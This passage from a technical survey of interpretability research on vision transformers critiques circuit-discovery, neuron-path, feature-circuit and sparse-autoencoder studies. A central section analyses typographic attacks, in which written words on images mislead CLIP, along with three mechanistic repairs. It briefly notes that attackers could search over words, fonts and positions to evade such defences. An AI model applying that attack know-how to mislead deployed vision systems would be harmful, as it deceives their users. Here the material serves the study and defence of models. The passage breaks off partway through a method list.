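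Certification shows that the search consistently makes the same choice, but it doesn't show that the choice is right. A rule that always selected the first 100 channels would be fully certified. Anani and colleagues write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept", but the theorem doesn't prove this.

Their evidence for the quality of the circuits comes mainly from ResNet-101. Certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with about a third of the channels, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. Anani and colleagues infer that unstable components are often harmful. However, they measured each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit biased towards predicting that class would score higher without recognising it any better. Their results on ImageNet-O suggest such a bias. They describe this dataset as containing only objects from outside ImageNet's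 1,000 classes, yet the certified circuits scored 98% on it, presumably by labelling those objects as their own class.

On ViT-B/16, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two points. For that model, Anani and colleagues certified 9,216 output channels of the MLP blocks rather than connections like Vi-CD's. They tested the certification of connections only on GPT-2 Small.

They also report an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 runs with different random seeds. This is much higher than Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8, but the runs differed only in which subsets of the same 50 images they used. A fair comparison would give both methods new images for each run.

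Applying the wrapper to Vi-CD would take a lot of computation. For ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues scored every image once and reused the scores for all 1,000 subsets, which took 2.4 seconds per class instead of about 1,000 seconds. Vi-CD's decisions depend on one another, so each subset would probably need its own full search. Redundancy would also be a problem, because if the search selected head A in half of the subsets and head B in the other half, the certified circuit would contain neither, although the model needs one of them.

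### Paths made of neurons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, also wanted to follow information from input to output, but they built their paths from neurons. For each image, they selected one neuron in every MLP block, starting in the first layer and each time adding the neuron that most increased the path's joint score. A path through a ViT-B/16 therefore has 12 neurons out of almost 37,000.

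The joint attribution score is

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_n \bar{w}_n \int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the probability of the correct class, $\bar{w}_n$ is the normal activation of neuron $n$, and $\alpha$ raises all the selected neurons together from zero to their normal values. Ordinary integrated gradients multiply each neuron's activation by its own gradient, and the results add up to the change in probability. This score multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients, so neurons also get credit for one another's effects. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.1, while another has an activation of 5 and no effect. Their true joint effect is 0.1, but the score is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. For ViT-L/32, the average score was 1.009, which is more than any probability can change.

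Interventions give better evidence that the neurons matter. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy when Wang and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero and when they doubled them. "Influence pattern" is an earlier method that selects the neuron with the largest integrated gradient in each layer. MAE-B/16 was first trained to reconstruct hidden image patches.

| Selected neurons | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/32 | MAE-B/16 |
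|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | +0.07 / −0.33 | +0.16 / −0.86 | −2.80 / −1.00 |
| Influence pattern | −0.50 / +0.46 | −1.41 / +1.12 | −15.67 / +4.15 |
| Neuron path | −2.40 / +2.04 | −5.28 / +5.02 | −26.50 / +7.28 |

Removing 12 neurons causes a striking loss of 26.5%. The gains from doubling are less informative because the method uses the correct label to select neurons that favour it.

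Wang and colleagues call the selected neurons a "path", but they measured the neurons' effect on the output, not whether the neuron in layer 4 responds to the one in layer 3. Their method also requires one neuron per layer, even if a class depends on five neurons in one layer and none in the next. They acknowledge that they left out attention, so their paths can't show how information moves between patches.

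Like Vi-CD, they found that related classes use similar parts of the network. They compared how often each neuron appeared in the paths for each class, and these frequencies were similar for classes with similar meanings. This comparison doesn't involve connections or Vi-CD's thresholds, so it makes the shared finding more credible.

### What the connections carry

Suppose Vi-CD keeps the connection from a head in layer 5 to the MLP block in layer 8 in its circuit for zebras. In a ViT-B, this connection carries a vector of 768 numbers for every token. The circuit doesn't show whether these vectors represent stripes, legs or the position of a patch. It also doesn't show which patches were involved, because the search replaces the connection's content for all tokens at once. The same connection may carry different information for two classes, so the overlap between the corgi circuits does not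 establish that the model performs the same computation for both.

Vi-CD uses its circuits to make CLIP less easily misled by written text, which suggests that the circuits contain causally relevant parts. But this result doesn't show what each connection carries. The paper proposes analyzing neurons together with connections.

The residual replacement study approaches the problem from the other side by building circuits from features. It estimates how strongly feature $u$ affects the class score $m$ through feature $d$ in the next layer:

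$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d \;(u - u_0)$$

Here $u_0$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. The search starts at the last layer and works backwards, keeping the features that most affect the ones it has already selected. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and Granny Smith apples specifically in layer 9. Another circuit combined contrast detectors into line detectors, and line detectors into curve detectors, much as researchers had found in InceptionV1. This partly answers Nanda's question about what transfers from convolutional networks.

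Circuits of features were also more faithful than circuits of neurons found by the same procedure, scoring 94.1% against 61.4% in the supervised model and 82.3% against 32.4% in CLIP. To test the links between features, the study removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured the activity of its features in later layers, which fell by 54.5% on average in the supervised model. The reduction was 35.6% for random circuits, so the evidence for specific links is weaker than the faithfulness scores suggest.

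In these circuits, a link from "green" to "Granny Smith" summarises everything that the attention heads and MLP blocks did between the two layers. The circuits don't identify which of these components were responsible, and the study acknowledges that it doesn't explain what the components do. Many of the strong links joined features with nearly the same direction, which means that the residual stream was mostly carrying a feature forward unchanged. Vi-CD does identify components, but it lacks the feature circuits' description of the information passed between layers.

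In October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* applied feature circuits to abstract concepts that nobody can photograph directly, such as "angry". It hypothesises that the model first recognises something concrete that people associate with the concept, such as fire or an upset face. The researchers chose icons as images because they have little background, and collected about 270,000 of them for 1,355 concepts. They then traced circuits in CLIP and DINO using transcoders trained to imitate the MLP blocks.

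They weighted each link by the activation of the earlier feature times its effect on the later one, and discarded negative links. To measure importance, they gave the target concept a value of 1 and worked backwards, dividing it among the earlier features in proportion to the weights. If only "fire" and "face" contribute to "angry", and "fire" contributes three times as much, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. Discarding the negative links hides any feature that counts against the concept, just as GAE hid the grass in the toy network.

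In the circuits the researchers found, colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects came before the abstract concept. For icons with written words, the route was different and ran from visual features to textual ones. The researchers also report that interventions on the intermediate features confirmed their causal role. This matters because the gradients used to trace the links are only approximations.

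The labels are less secure. GPT-5-nano, a language model, listed the things visible in the icons for each concept and marked which were present in each icon. The researchers labelled each feature according to how well its activity correlated with these marks, but allowed only labels for things present in the icon under study. If an "angry" icon shows fire, a face and the colour red, every feature in its circuit must be labelled as one of these or as something else marked as present. A feature that responds to any pointed shape could therefore be labelled "fire". Each transcoder also keeps 1,024 features active at a time, more than the 768 numbers in a Base-size model's token, which leaves many features from which to construct a plausible explanation. Researchers could test the labels by using icons from all 1,355 concepts to label the features, without restricting the labels to what the icon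 shows, and checking whether "fire" still comes before "angry".

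## Three explanations of why written text misleads CLIP

If someone writes "goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may label the image "goose". Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) credits Goh and colleagues with first describing it, and cites a benchmark on which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. One team has studied this failure in attention heads, another in the connections between components, and a third in the register neurons that create outlier tokens. Each team used its findings to develop a fix.

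### Heads that carry the word to the CLS token

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) first examines where in the network a written word becomes readable. The researchers printed a wrong class name at a random place on each image and trained two linear probes on the CLS token at every layer, one for the object and one for the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while the word was hard to detect in the first half of the network and then appeared abruptly. By the last layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate in all five sizes of OpenCLIP. Attention blocks raised the probes' accuracy and MLP blocks tended to lower it, so the researchers looked for the cause among the attention heads.

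They ranked the heads by how much of the CLS token's attention to patches falls on text:

$$T = \sum_{\text{images}} \frac{\text{attention to patches with text}}{\text{attention to all patches}}$$

For this step they used 10,000 photographs with text in the bottom two rows of patches. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network. Because the text was always in the same place, a head that favours the bottom of the image would also score highly. Hufe and colleagues checked the top head, in layer 6, on other images and found that this head, at least, responds to text. It attended more to the patches when text was present, and the ordinary photographs that activated it strongly contained watermarks or copyright tags.

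To select heads, the method works down the ranking from the top, switching off each head's contribution to the CLS token and keeping it off if accuracy on attacked images improves. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help. It selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in the larger models.

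Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' activity without switching them off. The CLS token's attention to itself seems to act as an off switch for these heads, like the attention sinks that Fesser and colleagues described. Raising this attention, which leaves less for the patches, made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. Shifting the effect in both directions is better evidence that the heads play a causal role than a single ablation.

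Dyslexify raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs with words on sticky notes. On ordinary ImageNet-100 images, no model lost more than 0.7 points, although the Large model lost 1.7 points on aircraft images and 1.2 on food images. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, added text had reduced accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

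The repair also removes much of CLIP's ability to read. ViT-B's accuracy at picking the word in a picture from a short list fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. This drop supports the claim that the heads transmit written words, but makes the repaired model unsuitable for any task that involves reading.

### Steering a set of connections

*Seeing Through Circuits* applied Vi-CD, its method for finding the connections a decision depends on, to OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. For each of 13 words that had proved effective at misleading the model, the researchers paired images containing the word with the same images without it, and searched for the connections through which the word has this effect.

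Instead of switching the connections off, they removed one direction from what each sending component outputs. For every patch position, they averaged the difference between the component's normalised outputs with and without text, which gives a direction $v$. When the model runs, they subtract the part of the output $h$ that points along $v$:

$$h' = h - \alpha \max(c, 0)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

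If $h$ is (3, 1) and $v$ is (1, 0), a strength $\alpha$ of 1 changes $h$ to (0, 1), and a strength of 0.5 changes it to (1.5, 1). An output that points away from $v$ does not change.

The table shows average results in percent, before and after steering. Attack success is the share of images for which the model's first answer is the written word.

| Text on the image | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
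|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The researchers chose the steering strength that would cut attack success by 90%, so that drop is less informative than the effect on ordinary images. Performance on those images fell only a little with steering for large or small text, but by 7.2 points with steering for border text.

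The rows for small and border text also need checking. In the main results, the rows for small, border and large text all start from nearly the same value, and the paper does not explain why. Another table gives unsteered success rates for the twelve words with detailed results, which average about 61% for small text, 67% for border text and 39% for large text. Only the large-text average matches the main results. The paper also lists results word by word, so they do not show whether steering derived from "orange" protects against "espresso".

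Steering the same number of random connections reduced attack success much less than steering the circuit did. Strongly steering connections outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, even increased attack success. The circuit therefore contains something specific to the attack.

In a second experiment, the researchers steered circuits for weapon classes to stop CLIP from matching harmless photographs with captions that had dangerous words added. The error rate fell from 11.7% to about 5%. But steering random connections as a control lowered it to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

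### Register neurons as an eraser

Outlier tokens lose their local content, so Jiang and colleagues located the largest area of text with a text detector and used the register neurons to turn the patches there into outliers. On RTA-100, a set of about 1,000 photographs with words on sticky notes, this reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. The 43% improvement in robustness they claim is this drop of 43 percentage points in attack success, not a gain in accuracy.

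The researchers compared each image's embedding with those of the correct label and the written label. If the model could choose only between these two labels, the rates are not comparable with those from tests with 100 or 1,000 classes, where it could give other answers.

This repair doesn't explain the failure, because register neurons normally activate on plain background and have no known role in reading. The experiment does suggest that the content of outlier patches is lost from the computation rather than moved elsewhere, since the word stopped influencing the answer.

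### Comparison with simple remedies

The three tests have almost nothing in common, so their headline numbers cannot rank the methods.

| | Dyslexify | Vi-CD steering | Register neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenCLIP, five sizes | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI CLIP |
| Attacked images | Sticky notes and printed words | Printed words | Sticky notes |
| Measure | Accuracy | Attack success and accuracy | Attack success |
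| Preparation | About an hour for ViT-B on one H200 processor | A circuit search for the attack | One search for the neurons |
| Extra work per image | None | Subtracting the directions | Detecting the text |
| Simple remedy tested | Blurring the text | None | Masking the text's pixels |

Hufe and colleagues describe Dyslexify as competitive with defences that rely on fine-tuning, but the only trained defence they tested was Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token for CLIP's text network and leaves the vision network unchanged. On the Large model, Dyslexify scored higher than Defense-Prefix on two of the three sticky-note sets (71.0% against 62.2% on RTA-100, for example) and much lower on the third (60.6% against 82.8%). None of the three teams compared its repair with a fine-tuned vision network, although such defences exist.

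Two of the teams tried editing the image to hide its text. In response to a reviewer, Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector and blurred whatever it found. On images with printed words, this was more accurate than Dyslexify at every model size, with 68.5% against 66.8% for ViT-B and 79.6% against 68.8% for ViT-G. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most 0.3 points. Jiang and colleagues replaced the text with the region's average colour, which reduced attack success to 7.6%, almost the same as the 7.5% from their neuron-based method.

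Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring requires running a text detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once. This is an advantage when computation is scarce, and the register method lacks it because it needs the same detector. Dyslexify only partly satisfies the sceptic who wanted mechanistic interpretability to outdo existing methods, since it needs less computation than blurring but is less accurate.

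Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the defence. They argue this is infeasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot optimise them with gradients. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep the ones that work.

### Do the accounts name the same components?

Nobody has compared the components directly, and the published results are not enough to do so. Dyslexify lists attention heads in models trained on one dataset of images and captions, while Vi-CD reports connections in a model that has larger patches and was trained on a different dataset. Vi-CD's circuits also cannot show which head in a layer receives the word.

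The two accounts seem to conflict over which layers matter. Dyslexify's heads are in the second half of the network, but *Seeing Through Circuits* reduced attack success by steering only the connections into early layers. Both could be right, because Hufe and colleagues' probes read only the CLS token and would miss any information about letters in the patch tokens. Early layers may recognise the letters within the patches, and later heads may then pass the word to the CLS token. If so, running both methods on one model should show that early steering reduces what Dyslexify's heads send to the CLS token.

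Even methods that look only for heads can choose different ones. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, searched only the last fifth of the layers, which excludes Dyslexify's top-ranked head in ViT-B. They took random directions in each head's output and calculated how much more attention to token $j$ would strengthen each direction:

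$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention score before the softmax, $A_j$ is the attention weight after it, $V_j$ is how strongly the token's value points in the chosen direction, and $F$ is the attention-weighted average of $V_j$ over all tokens. The result is large only if the head attends to the token and the token contributes more than average. A head counts as a reading head if text patches dominate this measure.

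This selection averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 across five models, compared with 68.5% in Dyslexify's published results, and both left accuracy on ordinary images at 81.0%. On ViT-B/16 the two were almost equal, at 68.7% and 68.3%. The search took less than a minute per model. Within limits, the exact number of heads switched off matters little. On ViT-H/14, switching off 15 or 24 heads gave about 76% and switching off four gave 66.5%, compared with 53.4% for the unrepaired model. Several sets of heads can therefore repair the same failure, much as different Vi-CD circuits can support the same classification.

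Liu, Ye and colleagues, the same group, object in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) that Dyslexify measures where a head attends but not what the attended tokens contain. Their newer method switches off a reading head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text. For ViT-bigG/14, this reduced the largest loss on ordinary images from 2.9 points to 0.4. On average, though, it also lowered accuracy on RTA-100 by one or two points.

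### What a successful repair proves

Written text misleads CLIP only if the network detects the letters, combines them into a word and passes the result to the CLS token. Blocking any of these steps prevents the error, so a successful repair does not show that one particular step is the cause.

Different interventions prove different things. Dyslexify removes activity that is normally present, and Vi-CD's steering subtracts part of it. If the error then disappears, and intervening on random components does not have the same effect, that activity must have contributed to the error. Jiang and colleagues instead forced neurons to activate where they would normally be inactive, so their success proves only that these neurons can influence the answer. If attack success were sufficient evidence, we would have to accept register neurons as an explanation of why CLIP reads.

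A repair can also succeed when the explanation behind it is incomplete. Blurring the word gives an estimate of how much accuracy CLIP loses by reading it, though a rough one, since blurring doesn't restore the part of the object underneath. On ViT-B, Dyslexify recovered 19.9 points and blurring recovered 21.6, so the selected heads account for most of the loss. On ViT-G, Dyslexify recovered 22.1 points and blurring recovered 32.9, so about a third of the recoverable loss must come from other parts of the model, possibly including heads that Dyslexify kept because object recognition also needs them.

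Text can also bypass the CLS token. Many systems that answer questions about images pass the patch tokens to a language model, and Dyslexify does not change those tokens. When Liu and colleagues switched off the reading heads for all tokens in seven such systems, accuracy on images with misleading text rose by 0 to 1.7 points, far less than in CLIP.

None of the three explanations accounts for why some words mislead CLIP and others do not. *Seeing Through Circuits* found that writing "espresso" around the border of an image changed CLIP's answer to "espresso" 79.7% of the time, while "wing" succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Both words are exact class names, so a mismatch with the class name can't be the reason. Researchers could measure whether the attention heads that Dyslexify identified pass "wing" to the CLS token as strongly as "espresso". If they do, another part of the model must determine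 whether CLIP answers with the word or the object.

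## Breaking internal activity into concepts

Knowing which heads and connections a decision uses does not reveal what the numbers passing through them represent. Studying single neurons is of limited help because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns spread across many neurons, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on DINOv2 and obtained a dictionary of 32,000 patterns, which the paper calls concepts. It then used the dictionary to question the assumption behind SAEs.

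### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a token vector $x$ into a long list of activations $z$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed vector, its dictionary entry $d_k$, and adds up the results:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative or small activations to zero, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned constants. In the classic version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

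$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for activity, which pushes the SAE to describe each token with few entries.

Suppose that tokens hold only two numbers, the constants are zero, and the dictionary has three entries: "upright line" (1, 0), "level line" (0, 1) and "slanted line" (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the token (3.1, 4) exactly from 3.1 of the upright line and 4 of the level line. It can also use 5 of the slanted line alone, which gives (3, 4) and a squared error of 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.71 and the approximate one has a loss of 0.51, so training favours using the slanted line alone.

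Fel and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit of about eight active entries per token. They also required every entry to be a weighted average of real token vectors, to keep the dictionary close to what the network produces. They trained it on 1.4 million ImageNet images, using DINOv2 Base with four registers. The dictionary reproduces just over 88% of the variance in the tokens, so the analysis misses the remaining 12%.

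The method depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which makes three claims about a network's activity:

- There are many more features than dimensions (here 32,000 entries for 768 numbers).
- The features are nearly independent directions, so that reading one hardly disturbs another.
- Only a few features are active in any one token.

A space of 768 dimensions can contain at most 768 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but it can contain far more that are nearly perpendicular. Fel and colleagues calculated an arrangement of 32,000 directions in which the largest overlap between any two was 0.066, where 1 means identical.

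### What three tasks read from the dictionary

Fel and colleagues trained linear probes for three tasks and translated the probes' weights into dictionary entries. They measured an entry's importance for a class by how much it adds to the average class score, which is its average activation times its overlap with the class's weight vector. Probes for different tasks used largely different entries. Classification used the most, though this may only reflect how many classes its probe has to separate.

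For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important concepts was what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. In a photograph of a rabbit, it is active across the grass and sky but not on the rabbit. This activity disappears when the rabbit is removed, so the concept is not a background detector. To check this, they masked random parts of the picture 8,000 times and found that the rabbit was the region that most affected the concept's activation.

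This finding shows how pictures of concepts can mislead. They usually show where an entry is active, and a viewer would conclude from this one that the model recognises rabbits by their surroundings. The finding also fits Shi and colleagues' account of lazy aggregation, in which a network spreads information about an object into the background.

An "Elsewhere" concept can rank highly partly because it covers a large area. An entry for ears with an activation of 4 on 10 of 256 patches averages 0.16, while an "Elsewhere" entry with an activation of 0.5 on 200 patches averages 0.39. Average activation is a fair measure for this classifier, which uses the CLS token together with the average of the patch tokens. It would not show which entries matter for a classifier that uses only the CLS token.

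Fel and colleagues interpret these entries as learned negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not at that location. The SAE might instead create this pattern itself, because it keeps only the largest activations for each token, roughly eight of them. Suppose that every token in the image carries a weak "rabbit" signal. On a plain patch of sky, few other entries are strongly active, so the SAE keeps the signal. On the rabbit itself, entries for fur, ears and eyes may be stronger, and the SAE would then discard the signal. Measuring how far each token points along the "Elsewhere" direction before the SAE discards the smaller activations would test this explanation. If the signal is just as strong on the rabbit, the negation comes from the SAE.

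For segmentation, which assigns a class to every part of the image, the 50 most important entries were all active along the edges of objects. The objects ranged from animal ears to towers and sea urchin spines, but the entries pointed in similar directions. This is somewhat puzzling because the probe also has to label the interiors of objects, which usually cover more patches.

For depth, Fel and colleagues altered photographs in five ways and recorded how the 100 most relevant entries responded. Local blurring suppresses shadows, for example, while warping distorts perspective. The entries fell into three groups:

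- Some respond to perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance.
- Some respond to shadows and gradual changes in light.
- Some respond to changes in fine detail, such as the transition from a sharp foreground to a blurred background.

People also use cues like these to judge depth with one eye, and DINOv2 learned them without any depth measurements. The division into three groups is less certain than the cues themselves, because many entries responded to several alterations and a different set of alterations could have produced different groups.

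The dictionary also helps address Joseph's question of what register tokens store. Hundreds of entries were active only on registers, and one was active only on the CLS token. The register entries responded to whole-image properties such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style, whereas the captions in Varma and colleagues' smaller SAE study mostly described high-level concepts. These results describe what the registers contain but do not show that the model uses it.

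### Signs that the activity is partly dense

The results did not fully match the linear representation hypothesis, under which every entry would be active only occasionally and the entries would spread out almost evenly in all directions. Some entries were active more often than that, and the spread was somewhat less even.

Three of the 32,000 entries were active across the whole dataset. They indicate whether a token lies towards the left, the right or the bottom of the image. Such entries are rare, but an SAE with about eight active entries per token is poorly suited to finding dense activity, because it has to describe that activity sparsely or leave it in the unexplained 12%.

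The directions departed further from the hypothesis. The entries started out random and became more alike during training, although one might expect them to move apart to avoid interfering with one another. Some pairs, such as the entries for white and black shirts, ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions. These pairs look like two ends of one scale, but the hypothesis would count the two ends as separate features. Entries often active together were only slightly more similar than others (a correlation of 0.28), so joint activity explains little of the clustering.

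Some of the similarity between dictionary entries may come from the SAE's design. Each entry has to be an average of real token vectors, which are unevenly spread through the space. Entries drawn from a narrow region will resemble one another whatever they represent. Fel and colleagues suggest that the uneven spread of the activity could explain the uneven dictionary. Repeating the analysis with an SAE that lacks the averaging constraint would show how much of the similarity comes from DINOv2.

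They also examined the tokens of one image without a dictionary. They found the three directions along which these tokens vary most and displayed each token's position along them as a colour. Neighbouring patches had similar colours, and the colours often changed at the edges of objects. A patch's position in the image explains only part of this pattern. By the last layers, the information about position has shrunk to a flat, two-dimensional sheet, and the smooth colours remained after they removed that information. The tokens of one image therefore seem to vary gradually along a few directions. A list of separate on-or-off features does not predict this gradual variation, though it does not rule it out.

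### Sums of shapes

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which a token is a sum of several mixtures, each blending a few fixed reference points called archetypes. For example, a token might combine a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy.

In a simple example, a horizontal line 4 cm long runs from "rabbit" on the left to "fox" on the right, and a vertical line 3 cm long runs up from its left end, from "near" to "far". Adding every point on the first line to every point on the second gives a rectangle of 4 by 3 cm, the Minkowski sum of the two lines. A token 1 cm from the left and 1.5 cm from the bottom is three parts rabbit to one part fox, and halfway between near and far.

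In general, each group $i$ of archetypes $a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots$ contributes a weighted average, and the token is the sum over a small set $S$ of active groups:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

Peter Gärdenfors had already described concepts as convex regions, where everything on the straight line between two members is also a member. In practice, this idea differs from the linear hypothesis because each mixture has a limit. A researcher can push a token along a "rabbit" direction forever, but if "rabbit" is the left edge of the rectangle, pushing further takes the token outside anything the network normally produces. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why pushing harder on SAE features often stops helping or makes things worse. Layer normalisation could also produce such a plateau, because it rescales a vector that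 grows too long.

The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from attention. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it lies in their convex hull, and the sum of several heads' outputs lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls. This is correct but doesn't prove the hypothesis. The value vectors are computed from each image's tokens, while the hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across images. The argument also covers only the attention block's output, not the rest of the residual stream.

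Fel and colleagues ran three tests and call the results preliminary:

1. They moved from one token to another along a straight line. The intermediate points soon lay far from any real token, while a path that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close.
2. They rebuilt each image's tokens as mixtures of archetypes chosen for that image. Ten archetypes gave a lower error than the SAE.
3. They recorded which archetypes were active together and sorted them. The sorted table showed distinct groups.

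The result of the path test is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. A sum of convex shapes is convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which tokens fill the whole shape. It is compatible with a version that Fel and colleagues allow for, in which different images use different groups of archetypes. The hopping path isn't evidence either way, because a path made of real tokens will always stay close to real tokens.

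The reconstruction test favored the archetypes, which were fitted to each image separately, while the SAE used the same dictionary for all images. A better comparison would fit ten ordinary directions to each image. The groups in the third test are the most suggestive result, but sorting tends to make groups appear, and the SAE's entries showed no such groups when the researchers looked at which were active together.

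Even if the hypothesis is right, one layer's activity may not reveal the archetypes. A regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, but it is also the sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions. A researcher who sees only the hexagon cannot tell whether the network combines three pairs of archetypes or two groups of three. The general proof in *Into the Rabbit Hull* does not account for shapes without this ambiguity, such as a triangle, which splits only into smaller triangles of the same form. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers should also use attention weights and earlier layers, where the separate parts may still be visible.

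### Features that follow the patch and features that jump

"Elsewhere" concepts show that an entry can be active far from its cause. Ro and colleagues tried to sort all of an SAE's features by how much they depend on context. They reused the pairs of shifted crops they had used to show that outlier tokens jump around. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most and compared its activity between the two crops on the patches they share.

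Their score is the average distance a feature's activity has to move to match between crops, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid. In CLIP-B/16, that grid is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of about 18.4. If all of a feature's activity moves by three patches, the score is 3/18.4, or about 0.16. For this model, the researchers call features that score below 0.14 local and those that score above it global. They chose that boundary because most features formed a cluster below it. About 29% of the features were global, and these were strongly active on outlier tokens and hardly active on others.

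They then subtracted each group from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes. The table shows the classification accuracy in percent, the segmentation overlap score, and the depth estimation error (lower is better).

| Features removed | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 / 25.9 / 0.884 | 80.7 / 24.9 / 0.806 |
| Global | 75.5 / 26.0 / 0.862 | 82.1 / 24.0 / 0.789 |
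| Local | 64.9 / 11.7 / 0.948 | 82.9 / 15.5 / 0.883 |

Segmentation clearly depends on the local features, and the same was true in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3. But the local group is also much larger, so removing it takes away more information overall. The classification results are harder to interpret because accuracy in the larger CLIP model rose when either group was removed. This suggests that subtracting features and rescaling the rest can by itself make the tokens easier for a linear classifier to use. Removing random groups of the same size would show how large this effect is.

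Calling a concept "local" also claims more than the score supports. The score measures whether activity stays in place when the crop moves by one patch, which is only loosely related to how much of the image the feature draws on. An "Elsewhere" concept will probably stay active on the same patches of grass after the shift, because the rabbit is still in the picture. It would count as local even though its evidence comes from another part of the image.

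### Depth in a few dozen directions

An SAE finds patterns without being told what to look for. Researchers can also start from a known quantity and measure how many directions it occupies. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this for depth in indoor scenes. It compares three large models: DINOv2, MAE (trained to reconstruct hidden patches) and iBOT, which combines elements of both.

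They first trained three decoders of increasing power on features from several layers. The table gives the percentage of depth estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| Model | Linear probe | Small network for each patch | Decoder that combines patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| iBOT | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 60.3 | 63.9 | 70.2 |

MAE gained most from the stronger decoders. Zhou and colleagues infer that MAE spreads depth information across patches, while DINOv2 keeps it in a form that a linear probe can extract. That can explain only part of the difference, because MAE with the strongest decoder still scores more than 20 points below DINOv2 with the weakest. Either MAE holds less depth information or all three decoders fail to extract some of it.

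They then applied singular value decomposition to the linear probe's weights, which ranks directions by how much the probe relies on them. They kept only the first $k$ directions of the features and reran the probe without retraining it. MAE reached more than 98% of its full linear score with 32 directions. DINOv2 needed at least 64, which they attribute to the finer detail it makes available. Accuracy fell sharply when they kept random directions instead, or everything except the first $k$.

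This agrees with Fel and colleagues, who used a different method and found that the most important entries for depth also occupied few dimensions. But the collapse follows largely from the experiment's design. A fixed probe reads only the directions in its weights, so it will fail when they are removed, even if the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows how little of the activity a depth probe needs, but it doesn't show how the network stores depth. Training a new probe on the remaining activity would test whether a second copy exists.

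Zhou and colleagues also report that geometric information peaks in DINOv2's middle layers and weakens as the features become better at identifying objects. Sanghavi saw a similar decline in information about boundaries and distance in a supervised model. The 32,000-entry dictionary describes the network's output, so it may miss geometric features that exist only in earlier layers.

### Where the names come from

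A dictionary entry is a list of numbers, so someone has to name it. Usually a person does this by looking at the images that activate it most. Because there can be tens of thousands of entries, researchers increasingly use captioning models and language models to name them.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a test of such names in September 2026, adapting one from language models:

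1. Find the ten images that activate a feature most and cut each into a grid of 4 by 4 squares.
2. Have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe every square.
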